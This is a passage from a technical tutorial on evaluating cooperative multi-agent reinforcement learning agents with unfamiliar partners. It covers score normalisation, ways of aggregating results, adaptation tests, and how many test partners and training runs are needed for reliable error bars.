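Subtracting can rank agents differently from dividing. An agent's regret with a partner is the best response's return minus the agent's own. X has regrets of 2 and 80, and Y has regrets of 12 and 50. Wang, Rahman and colleagues point out in *ROTATE* that the best response's return doesn't depend on the ego agent, so minimising average regret is the same as maximising average return. Y therefore has the lower average regret, 31 to X's 41, as well as the higher average return.

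Normalisation also showed that existing methods did worse with expert partners than with moderate ones. Raw returns can show the opposite, because a skilled partner raises the team's score. For example, an agent might earn 64 of a possible 80 points with a moderate partner and 110 of a possible 200 with an expert. Its return is higher with the expert, but its normalised score falls from 0.8 to 0.55. The comparison assumes that the approximate best responses are equally close to optimal for both groups. If training found poorer responses to the moderate partners, normalised scores with them would be too high.

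Ratios also depend on where zero falls on the game's scoring scale. Suppose the game above added 100 points to every team's score. The teams would cooperate no differently, but X's normalised mean would become 0.858 and Y's 0.867, which reverses the ranking. *ROTATE* uses zero as the lower limit because a bad enough teammate can reduce the return to zero in all of its tasks. Games with large fixed rewards or negative scores need a different lower limit, which the tester should subtract from both returns before dividing.

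Some tests divide by the partner's self-play score instead, as Wang, Rahman and colleagues did with partners that imitate people. This avoids training a best response, but the partner may play badly with a copy of itself, which inflates the ego agent's score. In the three-action game, a partner that plays action 1 in 80 per cent of games and action 2 in the rest earns only 0.72 in self-play. An ego agent that always plays action 1 earns 1.2 with that partner, so its score after division would be 1.67.

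### When an agent beats the best response

To estimate the best possible return with each test partner, *JaxAHT* trained a separate agent, called a best response, with that partner for 10 million steps. The estimate is the highest return for that partner in the cross-play matrix of partners and best responses. For some hand-written partners in Level-Based Foraging, the best return was already known, because a perfect response is easy to program.

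Even so, agents in the *JaxAHT* benchmark sometimes earned more than this estimate with a test partner they had never trained with. *JaxAHT* attributes this to skills carried over from training with varied partners. Some partners are hard to learn with from scratch, and an agent that has already learned the task with easier partners can get further. Longer training may also have contributed, since many of the benchmark's ego agents trained for 30 or 60 million steps.

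An estimate that is too low inflates every agent's score with that partner. If the best possible return is 200 but training finds only 150, an agent that earns 120 scores 0.8 instead of 0.6. Scores are probably most inflated with partners that are hard to learn with, which are often the ones a tester most wants to know about. Calculating how large an error would change the result shows whether the error matters. In the example above, X stays ahead of Y unless the true best return with the weak partner is above about 67, rather than the assumed 20, so a modest error wouldn't change the result.

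*JaxAHT* and *ROTATE* raise low estimates to the best return that any policy, including the agents under test, has achieved with the partner. This keeps every score at or below 1, but an agent's score then depends on which other agents are tested. Suppose agents A and B play with two partners, Ann and Ben, and the estimated best return with each is 100. Then a new agent, C, earns 150 with Ann.

| | Return with Ann | Return with Ben | Score before C's test | Score after C's test |
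|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90 | 50 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Agent B | 60 | 75 | 0.675 | 0.575 |

A falls behind B even though neither has changed. The estimates also gradually rise by luck, as scores do when researchers keep the best of many settings. Publishing the estimate for every partner, as *ROTATE* does, at least lets others convert old scores to the new scale. *JaxAHT* suggests a more basic improvement, starting best-response training from an agent that can already cooperate with many partners.

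### How an average can lose a partner

The choice of Aggr matters as much as the division. Suppose six of eight test partners in the three-action game always play action 1 and the other two always play action 2. The best response earns 2 with each partner. An ego agent that always plays action 1 has a normalised score of 1 with the first six partners and −1 with the other two. An agent that always plays action 3 scores 0.5 with all eight.

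| Way of combining the scores | Ego agent always plays action 1 | Ego agent always plays action 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Median | 1 | 0.5 |
| Interquartile mean | 1 | 0.5 |
| Worst partner | −1 | 0.5 |

The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Here the lowest quarter is the agent's scores with the two partners that play action 2, so the agent gets a perfect result even though it clashes with one partner in four.

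Wang and colleagues use the interquartile mean in ZSC-Eval because it is statistically reliable. Since one number can't show how much scores vary between partners, they recommend also reporting the range of the middle half of the scores. That range wouldn't help here because every score in the middle half is 1, but a list of all eight scores would show the problem.

The recommendation to use the interquartile mean comes from Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, who wanted fairer comparisons of learning algorithms when researchers can do only a few runs. A single extreme score can dominate a mean but not an interquartile mean. However, trimming extreme scores can also remove real failures, as in *SUN* (2026), a paper on how single agents explore. One version of its method collapsed in some runs on the two hardest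 mazes, and it ranked second by interquartile mean but fifth by median.

*SUN* treats this as a reason to prefer the interquartile mean, which describes typical performance. The argument is weaker for test partners. A training run may collapse through bad luck that another run would avoid, but an agent that always plays action 1 will fail every time it meets a partner that plays action 2. If researchers want to trim unusual runs, they can trim them separately for each partner and still report results for every partner.

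Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the optimality gap, the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, usually 1. With a target of 1 and no normalised score above 1, the gap is 1 minus the mean, so it ranks agents in the same order as the mean. Another measure is how often one agent beats another with a randomly chosen partner. Playing action 1 beats playing action 3 with six of the eight partners, or 75 per cent of the time. But this percentage leaves out the margins, which are a gain of 1 point with each of those six partners and a loss of 3 points with each of the other two.

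### The worst partner and the worst mix of partners

If failure with even one partner would be serious, the tester can report the agent's lowest score with any partner in the pool. This can give a very different result from the average. In *ROTATE*'s tests in the Cramped Room kitchen, agents trained with CoMeDi averaged 145 points and agents trained with a method called PAIRED averaged 86, but both had a normalised score of 0.27 with their worst partners.

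An agent's lowest score depends on a single pairing, so one unusual partner can decide it. Adding partners can lower this score but never raise it, so worst-case results from pools of different sizes aren't comparable. If the pool includes a saboteur that no agent can score with, every agent gets the same worst-case return and the test can't rank them.

Regret solves the problem with saboteurs. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, compare two ways to score the worst case:

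$$U_{\min}(\pi_e) = \min_k J(\pi_e, \pi_k) \qquad R_{\max}(\pi_e) = \max_k \left[ J(BR(\pi_k), \pi_k) - J(\pi_e, \pi_k) \right]$$

U_min is an agent's lowest return with any partner, and R_max is its largest regret. When nobody can score with a partner, every agent's regret is zero, so that partner does not affect R_max. In the opening example, X has the higher worst return (18 against Y's 8), but Y has the lower worst regret (50 against X's 80). Villin and colleagues recommend worst return where falling below some threshold is unacceptable, as in surgery. Worst regret suits cases where the aim is to avoid doing much worse than was possible. Calculating it requires a best response to every partner, so it is subject to the same estimation errors as normalisation.

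Villin and colleagues use these measures for training as well as testing. Most methods train with all partners equally often, which guarantees good results only for that mix. The minimax-Bayes approach instead looks for the policy that does best when the mix of partners is the worst possible for it:

$$\max_{\pi_e} \min_{\beta} \sum_k \beta_k\, J(\pi_e, \pi_k)$$

Here β_k is the share of partner k in the mix. For one fixed agent, the worst mix contains only its worst partner, so the agent's score is U_min. If a designer has to choose a policy before knowing the mix, the best choice may be a compromise. In the three-action game, if each partner always plays action 1 or always plays action 2, the solution is the safe action 3, because no policy can average more than 1 with an even mix. In the regret version, the designer chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case average regret.

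Villin and colleagues first tested the approach on three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. This game is small enough to calculate everything exactly, though it isn't fully cooperative, since each player has their own payoff. The nine training partners included one that always cooperates, one that always defects and one that copies the other player's last move.

| What the agent trained for | Average return | Worst return | Worst regret |
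|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average return | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 |
| Highest worst return | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Lowest worst regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 |

Each agent scores best on the measure it was trained for. The agent trained to maximize its worst-case return mostly defects. Its training concentrated on the partner that always defects, so it never learned how to play with one that cooperates, and its worst-case regret is high.

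Villin and colleagues then trained neural networks in two Overcooked-style kitchens. With unseen partners, minimax training, which maximizes the worst return, gave an average of 196 points and a worst result of 66, compared with 151 and 34 for training with an even mix of partners. Minimax training also had the higher average with the training partners, 267 to 210. Even-mix training directly optimizes that average, so it should have scored higher there, as it did in the prisoner's dilemma. It evidently did not reach the best policy, and part of the minimax method's advantage may be that it learns more efficiently. The results also come from only three runs with one set of training partners.

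### Testing rare situations directly

All of these scores depend on which situations come up during play. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) argue in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* that an average over ordinary games misses rare failures, even if the partners are people. A study of reasonable size may never include a partner who walks away from the keyboard, but a product with enough users will have many who do.

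Their remedy comes from software engineering, where programmers write unit tests that check whether a program handles specific difficult inputs correctly. For Overcooked, Knott and colleagues constructed situations in which any sensible player would know what to do, and checked whether the agent did it within a time limit. The tests fall into three groups:

- **Unusual states.** For example, a finished soup is sitting on the counter and the agent should deliver it.
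- **Unusual partners.** The partner insists on delivering a soup and the agent is in the way, so it should move.
- **Unusual partners that the agent can recognise only from memory.** The partner has stopped moving, and the agent should take over its work.

The researchers wrote several versions of each test, with the players and objects in different places, because small, irrelevant changes can alter what a learned agent does. They also played with trained agents themselves to find more weaknesses. They decided against searching automatically for the worst partner, because an unrestricted adversary could simply block the serving hatch.

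No agent trained by deep reinforcement learning passed more than 65 per cent of the tests. A hand-designed planning agent passed 86 per cent of the tests with unusual states and 95 per cent of those with unusual partners, so higher scores were possible. It also passed 75 per cent of the memory tests despite having almost no memory, which suggests that some of those tests require little memory. Starting training games from more varied situations improved test results but lowered the average reward in ordinary validation games, so a researcher who looked only at the average would have rejected that change.

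Unit tests cover only the failures their designers anticipated, and Knott and colleagues left out situations where the right move was debatable, so even a perfect score wouldn't prove that an agent is robust. The pass rate is also an average, and can hide a serious failure just as a mean return can. Unit tests are therefore most useful as a list of passes and failures, reported next to the scores from ordinary games.

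### A benchmark without an overall winner

Results also have to be combined across tasks. *JaxAHT* scored its training methods by their mean normalised return on five tasks: two sizes of Level-Based Foraging, the Overcooked kitchens Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, and a small version of Hanabi with three colours and three ranks. It left out two other kitchens because Wang and colleagues had found that they hardly separate good methods from bad ones. Every method that produces its own training partners had a total budget of 195 million steps, or 390 million for Coordination Ring.

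No method was best on every task, and ROTATE, FCP and CoMeDi each came first on at least one. FCP did surprisingly well for a simple method whose weaknesses had motivated several later ones. TrajeDi, another older method, which trains partners whose games unfold differently, also did surprisingly well. *JaxAHT* suggests that earlier comparisons may have controlled less strictly for the amount of computation.

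In its own paper, ROTATE had come first on five of six tasks by raw mean, normalised mean, interquartile mean and worst-partner score. It also led on those five by median, though it was practically tied with PAIRED on one. The way of combining scores therefore doesn't explain why it lost its lead in *JaxAHT*. Differences in tuning and test partners are more likely reasons. *ROTATE* used hand tuning and 15 random combinations of settings per method and task, compared with up to 140 combinations in *JaxAHT*, and the two studies used different test pools.

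*JaxAHT* also compared three ways of training an ego agent with a fixed set of partners: plain PPO, LIAM and MeLIBA. The last two add a learned summary of how the current partner behaves. In Level-Based Foraging the summary made little difference, and in the small Hanabi game LIAM and MeLIBA both did much worse than plain PPO. In Overcooked, MeLIBA did much better than the other two. *JaxAHT* attributes this to cooks having to take complementary roles, which makes the right response depend heavily on the partner. In an average over all five tasks, MeLIBA's losses in Hanabi would partly cancel its gains in Overcooked, and the result would depend on how many Overcooked kitchens the researchers had included.

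## Telling adaptation from a safe fixed strategy

Methods such as MeLIBA are meant to adapt to their partners, but an agent can score well with held-out partners without adapting if it has found one way of playing that suits almost everyone. To find out whether an agent adapts, a tester has to let it play with the same partner more than once.

Suppose an agent and its partner play the three-action game for ten rounds and see each other's action after every round. The partner always plays action 1 or always plays action 2, with equal probability. The safe agent always plays action 3. The guesser plays action 1 in the first round and then copies its partner's last action. The watcher does the same but starts with action 3.

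| Ego agent | Average return in round 1 | Average return in each later round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe agent | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Guesser | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| Watcher | 1 | 2 | 19 |
| Best response | 2 | 2 | 20 |

The guesser earns 20 if the partner plays action 1 and 16 if it plays action 2, which averages 18. In a one-round test, the safe agent would score higher than the guesser and be indistinguishable from the watcher. Over T rounds, the guesser averages 2T − 2 and the safe agent earns T, so the guesser is ahead only after at least three rounds.

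The watcher does so well because it learns its partner's convention without losing points. If agents saw only their own payoffs, they would learn nothing from action 3, since its payoff is always 1. An agent would then have to risk action 1 to learn anything, which would lower its first score.

Training with many partners doesn't guarantee that an agent learns to adapt. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a 16-round game in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four signals. Bob gains a point for guessing the number, loses one for a wrong guess, and scores zero if he bails out. He learns the right answer after each round. Each Alice has her own code. Bob would average about 12 points if he bailed out the first time he saw each signal and remembered what it meant.

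Ni and colleagues trained a single agent with larger and larger pools of partners. With large pools, the agent settled on a fixed policy and did worse than a method that identifies the partner's strategy and then picks a specialist to match. Their explanation is that training can get stuck on a fixed policy that does fairly well with everyone, because it is easier to find than an adaptive one, which needs several strategies and a memory of the partner.

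### What the test needs

A test of adaptation needs a few things that an ordinary held-out test can do without:

- **Repeated episodes with the same partner.** The number of episodes should match the intended use, because it affects which agent wins.
- **A memory reset between partners.** Otherwise a guesser that has just played with an action-1 partner starts the next pairing with what it learned from the last one, and its score depends on the order of the partners.
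- **Returns plotted by episode.** A total of 10 could come from a safe agent or from one that starts badly and improves.
- **A non-adapting agent for comparison.** One choice is the best fixed policy for the pool, here the safe agent. Another is the same ego agent with its memory wiped before every episode. Wiping reduces the guesser's total from 18 to 0 and the watcher's from 19 to 10, and leaves the safe agent's unchanged.
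- **The best response to each partner.** A flat curve means little if the agent already earns nearly everything it could.

In larger games, a rising score doesn't always show adaptation to the partner, because the agent may be learning about the kitchen instead. To check, the tester can replace the agent's memory with a record of play in the same kitchen with a different partner. If the score stays just as high, the agent wasn't using information about the original partner.

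### Zero-shot and few-shot tests

Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, distinguish zero-shot tests, which cover only the first meeting, from few-shot tests, which measure how quickly an agent improves over a small number of games with a new partner. For few-shot tests they use adaptation regret, which is the ego agent's regret added up over all the games:

$$R_T(i,j) = T\,C_j^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_{ij}^t\right]$$

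T is the number of games, Cᵗ is learner i's score with partner j in game t, and C* is the best possible score with that partner. In the ten-round example, regret is 10 for the safe agent, 2 for the guesser and 1 for the watcher.

Regret combines an agent's starting score with its improvement, so it can hide whether the agent starts well or improves well. After two rounds, the safe agent and the guesser both have a regret of 2, although only the guesser has learned anything. Nekoei and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also plot scores after different numbers of games.

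Researchers tested Hanabi agents with sets of five partners with fixed policies. The agents adapted by continuing to train, which changed their network weights. They needed millions of games to adapt to partners trained with other methods, and tuning the settings didn't reduce that number to anywhere near a handful.

The ranking also depended on the number of games played. With the most diverse set of partners, an agent trained with Off-Belief Learning and one trained with IQL, a much simpler method, started from the same score. The IQL agent was ahead after 20,000 games, and the Off-Belief Learning agent overtook it only after about 200,000. The owner of a household assistant would not wait through even 20,000 attempts.

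"Few-shot" can also mean learning from recordings, as with the ten sample games in the Hanabi Challenge. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), the paper behind AH2AC2, uses the term for adapting offline from a small sample of data, again to partners that don't change. These tests measure different skills, since an agent that learns well from recordings may never risk trying action 1 to see what happens. A report should therefore state what the agent receives and whether its weights may change.

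### Flat curves in Overcooked V2

In-context reinforcement learning is meant to make adaptation much faster. A sequence model, usually the type of neural network behind language models, chooses each action from a record of its recent play, and its weights stay fixed during the test. This approach has worked in single-agent tasks. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces the ICRL4AHT benchmark to test whether it also works with unfamiliar partners.

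The two main methods tested were Algorithm Distillation (AD) and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT). AD trains a model on records of agents improving from random to expert play with a partner, in the hope that the model will reproduce the improvement. DPT learns to predict an expert's action from a sample of play with the partner.

The training partners were 80 learned policies, and the test partners came from four hand-written families. On average, a hand-written policy and a learned one chose different actions in more than half of the situations. Each agent played 100 episodes with each test partner, and a correct delivery earned 20 points while a wrong one lost 20. One track of the benchmark tests new partners in six familiar kitchens. These are the returns by family, averaged over the kitchens:

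| Test family | How it plays | AD | DPT | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe-aware | Looks up the current recipe and follows it | −3.5 | −3.7 | −1.0 |
| Territory | Mostly stays in its own part of the kitchen | 0.0 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| Assembly line | Usually does one stage of the work, such as plating | 8.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Utility-greedy | Does whichever job looks most valuable | 27.4 | 27.0 | 25.6 |
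| All four | | 8.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

Most of the points come from the utility-greedy partners, which can cook without help. In four of the six kitchens, an ego agent choosing random actions scored between 35 and 40 with these partners, and AD and DPT scored 40. A good score with such a partner is therefore not evidence of cooperation or adaptation.

The near-tie with random play is partly due to one kitchen, a tall one with long walks between ingredients and pots. In that kitchen, AD averaged −7.9 and DPT −15.9, while random play scored 0. In the other five kitchens, AD averaged 11.3, DPT 12.0 and random play 8.9, so the trained agents had learned something useful about cooking.

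AD and DPT showed little sign of learning about their partners. The average difference in returns between the first 20 episodes and the last 20 was small. That comparison alone could miss fast learning, because an agent that reached its best in the second episode would already be at its best for 19 of the first 20, but returns were also flat from one episode to the next. DPT adds an episode to its memory only when the episode is over, so it cannot adapt during the first one. AD updates its memory at every step and might adapt within the first episode, but its scores with the harder families suggest that it gained little if it did.

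Jing and colleagues compared the agents with random play, not with a best response to each test partner, so it's unclear how much better the agents could have done. Some territory partners hoard ingredients or hardly move, which limits what any ego agent could earn with them.

Scores rose moderately when Jing and colleagues tested the agents in familiar kitchens with held-out learned partners, which are closer to the training partners. But the agents still improved only weakly during play, so their fixed habits probably suited these partners better. Someone who saw only the average score could easily mistake this for better adaptation.

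The other track pairs the hand-written partners with new kitchens. AD averaged 2.6, DPT 6.9 and random play 8.0. One of the new kitchens is a training kitchen turned upside down, with the pot at the bottom instead of the top. With utility-greedy partners, random play earned 17.9 there, AD 3.3 and DPT 2.3, so the trained agents probably got in the way. Because this track changes the partners and the kitchen together, we can't tell how much each contributes to a low score. Testing familiar partners in the new kitchens would have helped separate the two effects.

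Jing and colleagues tried several remedies. Adding the partner's latest action to AD's input raised its average with new partners from 8.1 to 9.0, but lowered it in new kitchens from 2.6 to −0.5. Larger models helped a little. A memory of up to 10,000 steps, about 100 episodes, helped in some kitchens but not much in the hardest. AMAGO, which is trained to maximise return instead of predicting actions, averaged 8.3 with new partners and 3.4 in new kitchens. One poor setting therefore doesn't explain the failure, although all these results are from one game and one training dataset.

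### Partners that change

Real partners can change their minds. Suppose the partner in the ten-round game plays action 1 for five rounds, then action 2 for five. The guesser, which copies the partner's last action, loses 2 points once, when the partner switches, and ends with 16. Another agent starts with action 1 and then matches its partner's most frequent action so far. It earns 10 points in the first half and loses 10 in the second, because action 1 stays the most frequent until the end. This agent finishes 10 points behind the safe agent even though it adapts to its partner.

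*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) includes a test of this kind in Overcooked. Its agent, TALENTS, keeps a weight for each of several partner types and raises the weights of those that best predict the partner's actions. After each update, it also shares a little weight among all the types so that it never rules one out. The researchers switched partners halfway through an episode and compared TALENTS with a version that didn't share weight. That version failed to recognise the new partner and scored lower in the second half. Since the two versions differ only in the sharing step, this is good evidence that sharing matters.

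### When the test partner adapts too

Nekoei et al. and Jing et al. kept their partners' policies fixed, so any improvement had to come from the ego agent. If the partner can adapt, the improvement may come from the partner instead. Suppose the ego agent always plays action 1, and the partner starts with action 2 but then copies the ego agent's last action. The return rises from −2 to 2 after one round, even though the ego agent has not adapted.

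Two adaptive agents can also interfere with each other. In the next table, an agent that leads repeats its first action for all ten rounds, and an agent that follows copies the other agent's previous action. The ego agent starts with action 1 and the partner with action 2.

| | Partner leads | Partner follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Ego agent leads** | −20 | 16 |
| **Ego agent follows** | 16 | −20 |

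Two followers swap actions every round and never match. Two watchers do better, but both play action 3 first, copy each other and stay there, earning 10 when they could have earned 20. Who leads is therefore also a convention that the rules of the game don't settle.

*ConventionPlay* trains an agent to lead as well as follow. Some of its training partners have one fixed convention, and others can follow several, but not all. The agent must work out which kind of partner it has, then steer a flexible partner towards the best convention they can share or adopt a rigid partner's convention. This matters most when some conventions earn higher rewards than others, because an agent that always follows may settle for a poor one.

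The experiments use three games. Players try to match actions over 20 rounds in one and meet at one of six landmarks in another. In the third, Task Relay, they build an object by one of five routes and have to divide the work. The table shows percentage best-response-normalised returns for the versions where every convention has a different value. FCP's training partners are all fixed, while SyKLRBR trains agents in levels, each responding to the levels below it.

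| Game | Test partner | FCP | SyKLRBR | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | Fixed | 95 | 93 | 86 |
| | Trained follower | 39 | 42 | 81 |
| | Hand-written follower | 49 | 46 | 51 |
| Landmarks | Fixed | 87 | 88 | 97 |
| | Trained follower | 75 | 74 | 91 |
| | Hand-written follower | 63 | 63 | 78 |
| Task Relay | Fixed | 53 | 61 | 63 |
| | Trained follower | 18 | 4 | 67 |
| | Hand-written follower | 28 | 11 | 68 |

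In the matching game, ConventionPlay would rank last of these three when tested with fixed partners, but first by a wide margin when tested with trained followers. Some of that margin is probably because the researchers produced the trained followers in much the same way as ConventionPlay's own training partners. With hand-written followers, its lead almost disappears in this game but remains large in the other two games.

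ConventionPlay does worse with fixed partners in the matching game because it spends rounds finding out whether they will adapt. When the partner stuck to the least valuable convention, most other agents switched to it within one to three rounds, while ConventionPlay took three to six. In tests that varied how long partners stayed flexible before committing to an action, ConventionPlay's advantage was larger when partners stayed flexible longer.

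Flexible partners can be harder to work with than fixed ones. In the version of Task Relay where all routes give the same reward, SyKLRBR got 89 per cent of the possible return with fixed partners and 9 per cent with trained followers. *ConventionPlay* attributes such collapses to a deadlock in which each agent waits for the other to commit. FCP got 85 per cent with the same followers, so a deadlock isn't inevitable.

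An agent that learns to lead may do badly with a partner that also tries to lead. In an earlier version, from April 2026, *ConventionPlay* also reports how agents play with copies of themselves. In a matching game with unequal payoffs, the ConventionPlay agent reached only 60 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for SyKLRBR. Both copies trying to lead could explain this result, though in the landmark game ConventionPlay did slightly better with its copy than SyKLRBR did.

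When partners adapt, the tester therefore has to specify which agent is expected to yield. The hand-written followers in Task Relay never choose a route themselves, so an ego agent that waits for them will score badly, even if it would work very well with a partner that leads. If the agent's job is to defer, the pool should consist mainly of partners that lead. If it has to work with both leaders and followers, the tester should label each partner as fixed, leading or following, state how long it persists before yielding, and report the scores for each kind separately.

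## How many test partners are enough

An agent's score with each kind of partner is reliable only if the test includes enough partners of that kind. How many partners a test needs depends first on whether the held-out pool includes every partner the agent is meant to work with or only a sample of them.

If a warehouse uses six models of robot and the ego agent will never work with any others, a test with all six covers every possible partner. The only random error left comes from luck in individual games, and playing more games reduces it. Usually, though, the test partners are a sample of the partners the agent could meet. A company that tests a household assistant with twenty partners wants to know how it will do with future customers. A different twenty would have given a different average, and playing more games with the same twenty can't remove that error.

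### Partners and episodes

Suppose a tester draws P partners at random and plays E episodes, or single games, with each. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured mean return and the true mean over all possible partners:

$$SE^2 = \frac{\sigma_P^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{P\,E}$$

σ_P is the standard deviation of the ego agent's average return from partner to partner, and σ_E is the standard deviation from episode to episode with the same partner. Extra partners shrink both terms, but extra episodes shrink only the second.

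With σ_P = 5 and σ_E = 3, a budget of 4,000 episodes gives these errors:

| Partners | Episodes with each | Error if the pool is a sample | Error if the pool is the whole target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 2.50 | 0.05 |
| 40 | 100 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| 400 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

With four partners, the error doesn't fall below 2.5, no matter how many episodes they play. A few episodes with each partner are often enough. Yang and colleagues played ten episodes with each of their 12 partners in Burrito. With the standard deviations above, that would give an error of 1.47, and playing 100 episodes with each partner would lower it only to 1.45.

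The formula assumes that partners are drawn randomly and independently. If researchers chose them for diversity, for example using a determinant-based measure, the formula no longer measures the distance to any real population's average.

A small pool can also rank agents in the wrong order. In the three-action game, "always 1" beats the safe agent only in pools where more than three quarters of the partners play action 1. If half of all possible partners play action 1 and the other half play action 2, the safe agent is better overall, but "always 1" can still score higher in a small random pool.

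| Partners in the pool | Chance that "always 1" wins | Chance of a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 0% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 25% |
| 12 | 1.9% | 5.4% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 40 | 0.03% | 0.08% |

If the tester also tries an agent that always plays action 2, the chance that one of the two conventions beats the safe action doubles, because an excess of partners who follow either one can produce this result.

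Twenty partners seem to be enough here because the true gap between the two agents is a full point. If 70 per cent of possible partners play action 1, the true average for "always 1" is 0.8, which is 0.2 below the safe agent's. A test with 20 partners would then rank "always 1" above the safe agent 24 per cent of the time, and the tester would need roughly 230 partners to bring that below 5 per cent.

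### Comparing two agents on the same partners

Many tests only have to find out which of two agents is better. If both agents play with the same partners, an unusually difficult pool lowers both scores and much of the error cancels. When each agent's returns have standard deviation σ across partners, and the two agents' returns have correlation ρ, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE_{\text{diff}}^2 = \frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{P}$$

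leaving out the small contribution from episodes. With σ = 5 and ρ = 0.9, an error of 0.5 takes 20 shared partners. With a separate random pool for each agent, it would take 200 partners per agent.

Some evidence suggests that the same partners are often difficult for different agents. Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, paired Hanabi agents from several training methods with the same 40 self-play agents. Some of the 40 were easy for nearly every agent to work with, and others were consistently hard.

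The paper's own method, ScaPT, averaged 15.95 points with these partners, and an older method, MEP, averaged 15.64. Each average has a reported standard error of about 3 points. If the two methods had been tested with different partners, a lead of 0.31 would be too small to distinguish from chance. Because they were tested with the same 40, much of that error may cancel, and comparing their scores partner by partner would be a better test of the lead.

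Sharing partners doesn't always help. In the three-action game, a partner that suits "always 1" is the worst possible partner for "always 2", so the correlation between their scores is −1. The difference between their scores is then 4 or −4 with every partner, and the standard error of the mean difference is about 40 per cent larger than with separate pools. When "always 1" is compared with the safe agent, sharing doesn't change the standard error, because the safe agent earns 1 with everyone.

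### A test with 96,000 episodes

Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, used shared partners in a version of the video game Lunar Lander. One player controls the main engine and the other controls the side thrusters, so neither can land alone. They compared four training methods, with ten training runs of each. They tested every run for 40 episodes with each of 60 partners, 15 from each of four families.

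One family consisted of simulated partners with human-like reaction delays and limited perception. For every method, the standard deviation of returns across the 15 partners in this family was above 100 points, compared with 7 to 29 in the other families. The standard error due to partners is therefore at least 26 points for the delayed partners and between about 2 and 7 for the rest. Reducing the standard error for the delayed family to 7.5 points would take about 180 partners. Drawing the same number of partners from every family is simple but gives very uneven precision.

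Testing both methods with the same partners made this comparison much more precise. With the delayed partners, agents trained on that kind of partner beat FCP agents by 20.8 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.1 to 43.7). If each method had been tested with a different set of 15 delayed partners, the variation between partners alone would have made the interval more than 140 points wide.

Simmons and colleagues calculated their intervals with a two-way bootstrap, which imitates repeating the study by resampling its results:

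1. Average the episodes of each pairing of a run with a partner, so that each pairing counts once.
2. Draw ten runs at random from the ten, allowing repeats, and 15 partners from the 15 in the same way.
3. Calculate the mean over all pairings of the drawn runs with the drawn partners.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and take the middle 95 per cent of the means.

Resampling single episodes instead would have made the intervals several times too narrow, because 40 episodes with one partner still sample only one partner. Every run also has to use the same draw of partners. If each of the ten runs had its own draw, lucky and unlucky draws would average out across runs, and the error due to partners would look about three times too small.

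When comparing two methods, Simmons and colleagues used the same draw of partners for both but drew the runs separately, because a run of one method doesn't correspond to any particular run of the other. The intervals still don't include error from the choice of the four partner families. For predicting results with a fifth family, the relevant sample size is the four families rather than the 60 partners.

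### Training runs vary too

If the claim is about a training method rather than one finished agent, the ego agents are a sample as well. With R training runs that all play with the same P partners, the standard error becomes

$$SE^2 = \frac{\sigma_R^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_{RP}^2}{R\,P} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{R\,P\,E}$$

σ_R measures how much the runs differ in their average return over all partners. σ_RP measures how much single pairings do better or worse than the run's and the partner's averages would predict, for example because their conventions clash.

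If the standard deviations are 2 for runs, 5 for partners, 3 for pairings and 3 for episodes, then five runs, 40 partners and 20 episodes per pairing give a standard error of 1.21. Doubling the partners lowers it to 1.07 and doubling the runs lowers it to 1.02, but doubling the episodes barely changes it.

Self-play in the three-action game is an extreme case, because all the variation in scores comes from the pairings. If both conventions are equally common among runs and partners, every run and every partner averages 0 across its pairings, but each pairing earns 2 or −2. With 20 partners, the standard error is 0.45 for one run and 0.2 for five.

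Sharing partners does not reduce the variation between runs. With σ_R = 2 and ten runs of each method, the standard error of the difference between two methods is at least 0.89, even with unlimited partners. Reliably detecting a one-point difference would take more than 60 runs of each method, so adding runs would help more than adding partners.

Hui and colleagues ran each method four times in five-player Hanabi. When they increased the number of training partners from 8 to 15, ScaPT's average score with the 40 test partners fell from 11.39 to 9.10, which they interpret as a sign that a training population can be too large. The reported uncertainties are 1.60 and 1.81. If these are independent standard errors, the standard error of the difference is 2.4, slightly more than the drop. Two other methods also dropped, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but four runs are few for a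 conclusion about the best population size.

### Why entries in a cross-play matrix are not independent

In an inter-seed cross-play matrix, the same runs supply both the ego agents and the partners. Eight runs fill 56 off-diagonal cells, but each run appears in 14 of them, so one unusual run affects a quarter of the data.

Forkel and colleagues criticise the usual way of calculating error bars because it treats every off-diagonal entry as if it came from a fresh pair of runs. Most papers divide the standard deviation of these entries by the square root of their number. The mean is unbiased, but this "naive" error bar is generally wrong.

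Forkel and colleagues propose using each run only once. For a two-player game, they divide the runs into pairs, average each pair's scores over both seatings, and treat the pairs as independent samples. Eight runs give four samples, and the standard error is the standard deviation of those four averages divided by √4.

This gives a correct formula but uses only four of the 28 possible pairs. Whether the other 24 are worth having follows from work by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, who in 1948 derived the variance of averages over all pairs in a sample, which he called U-statistics. For the mean cross-play score of S runs, it is

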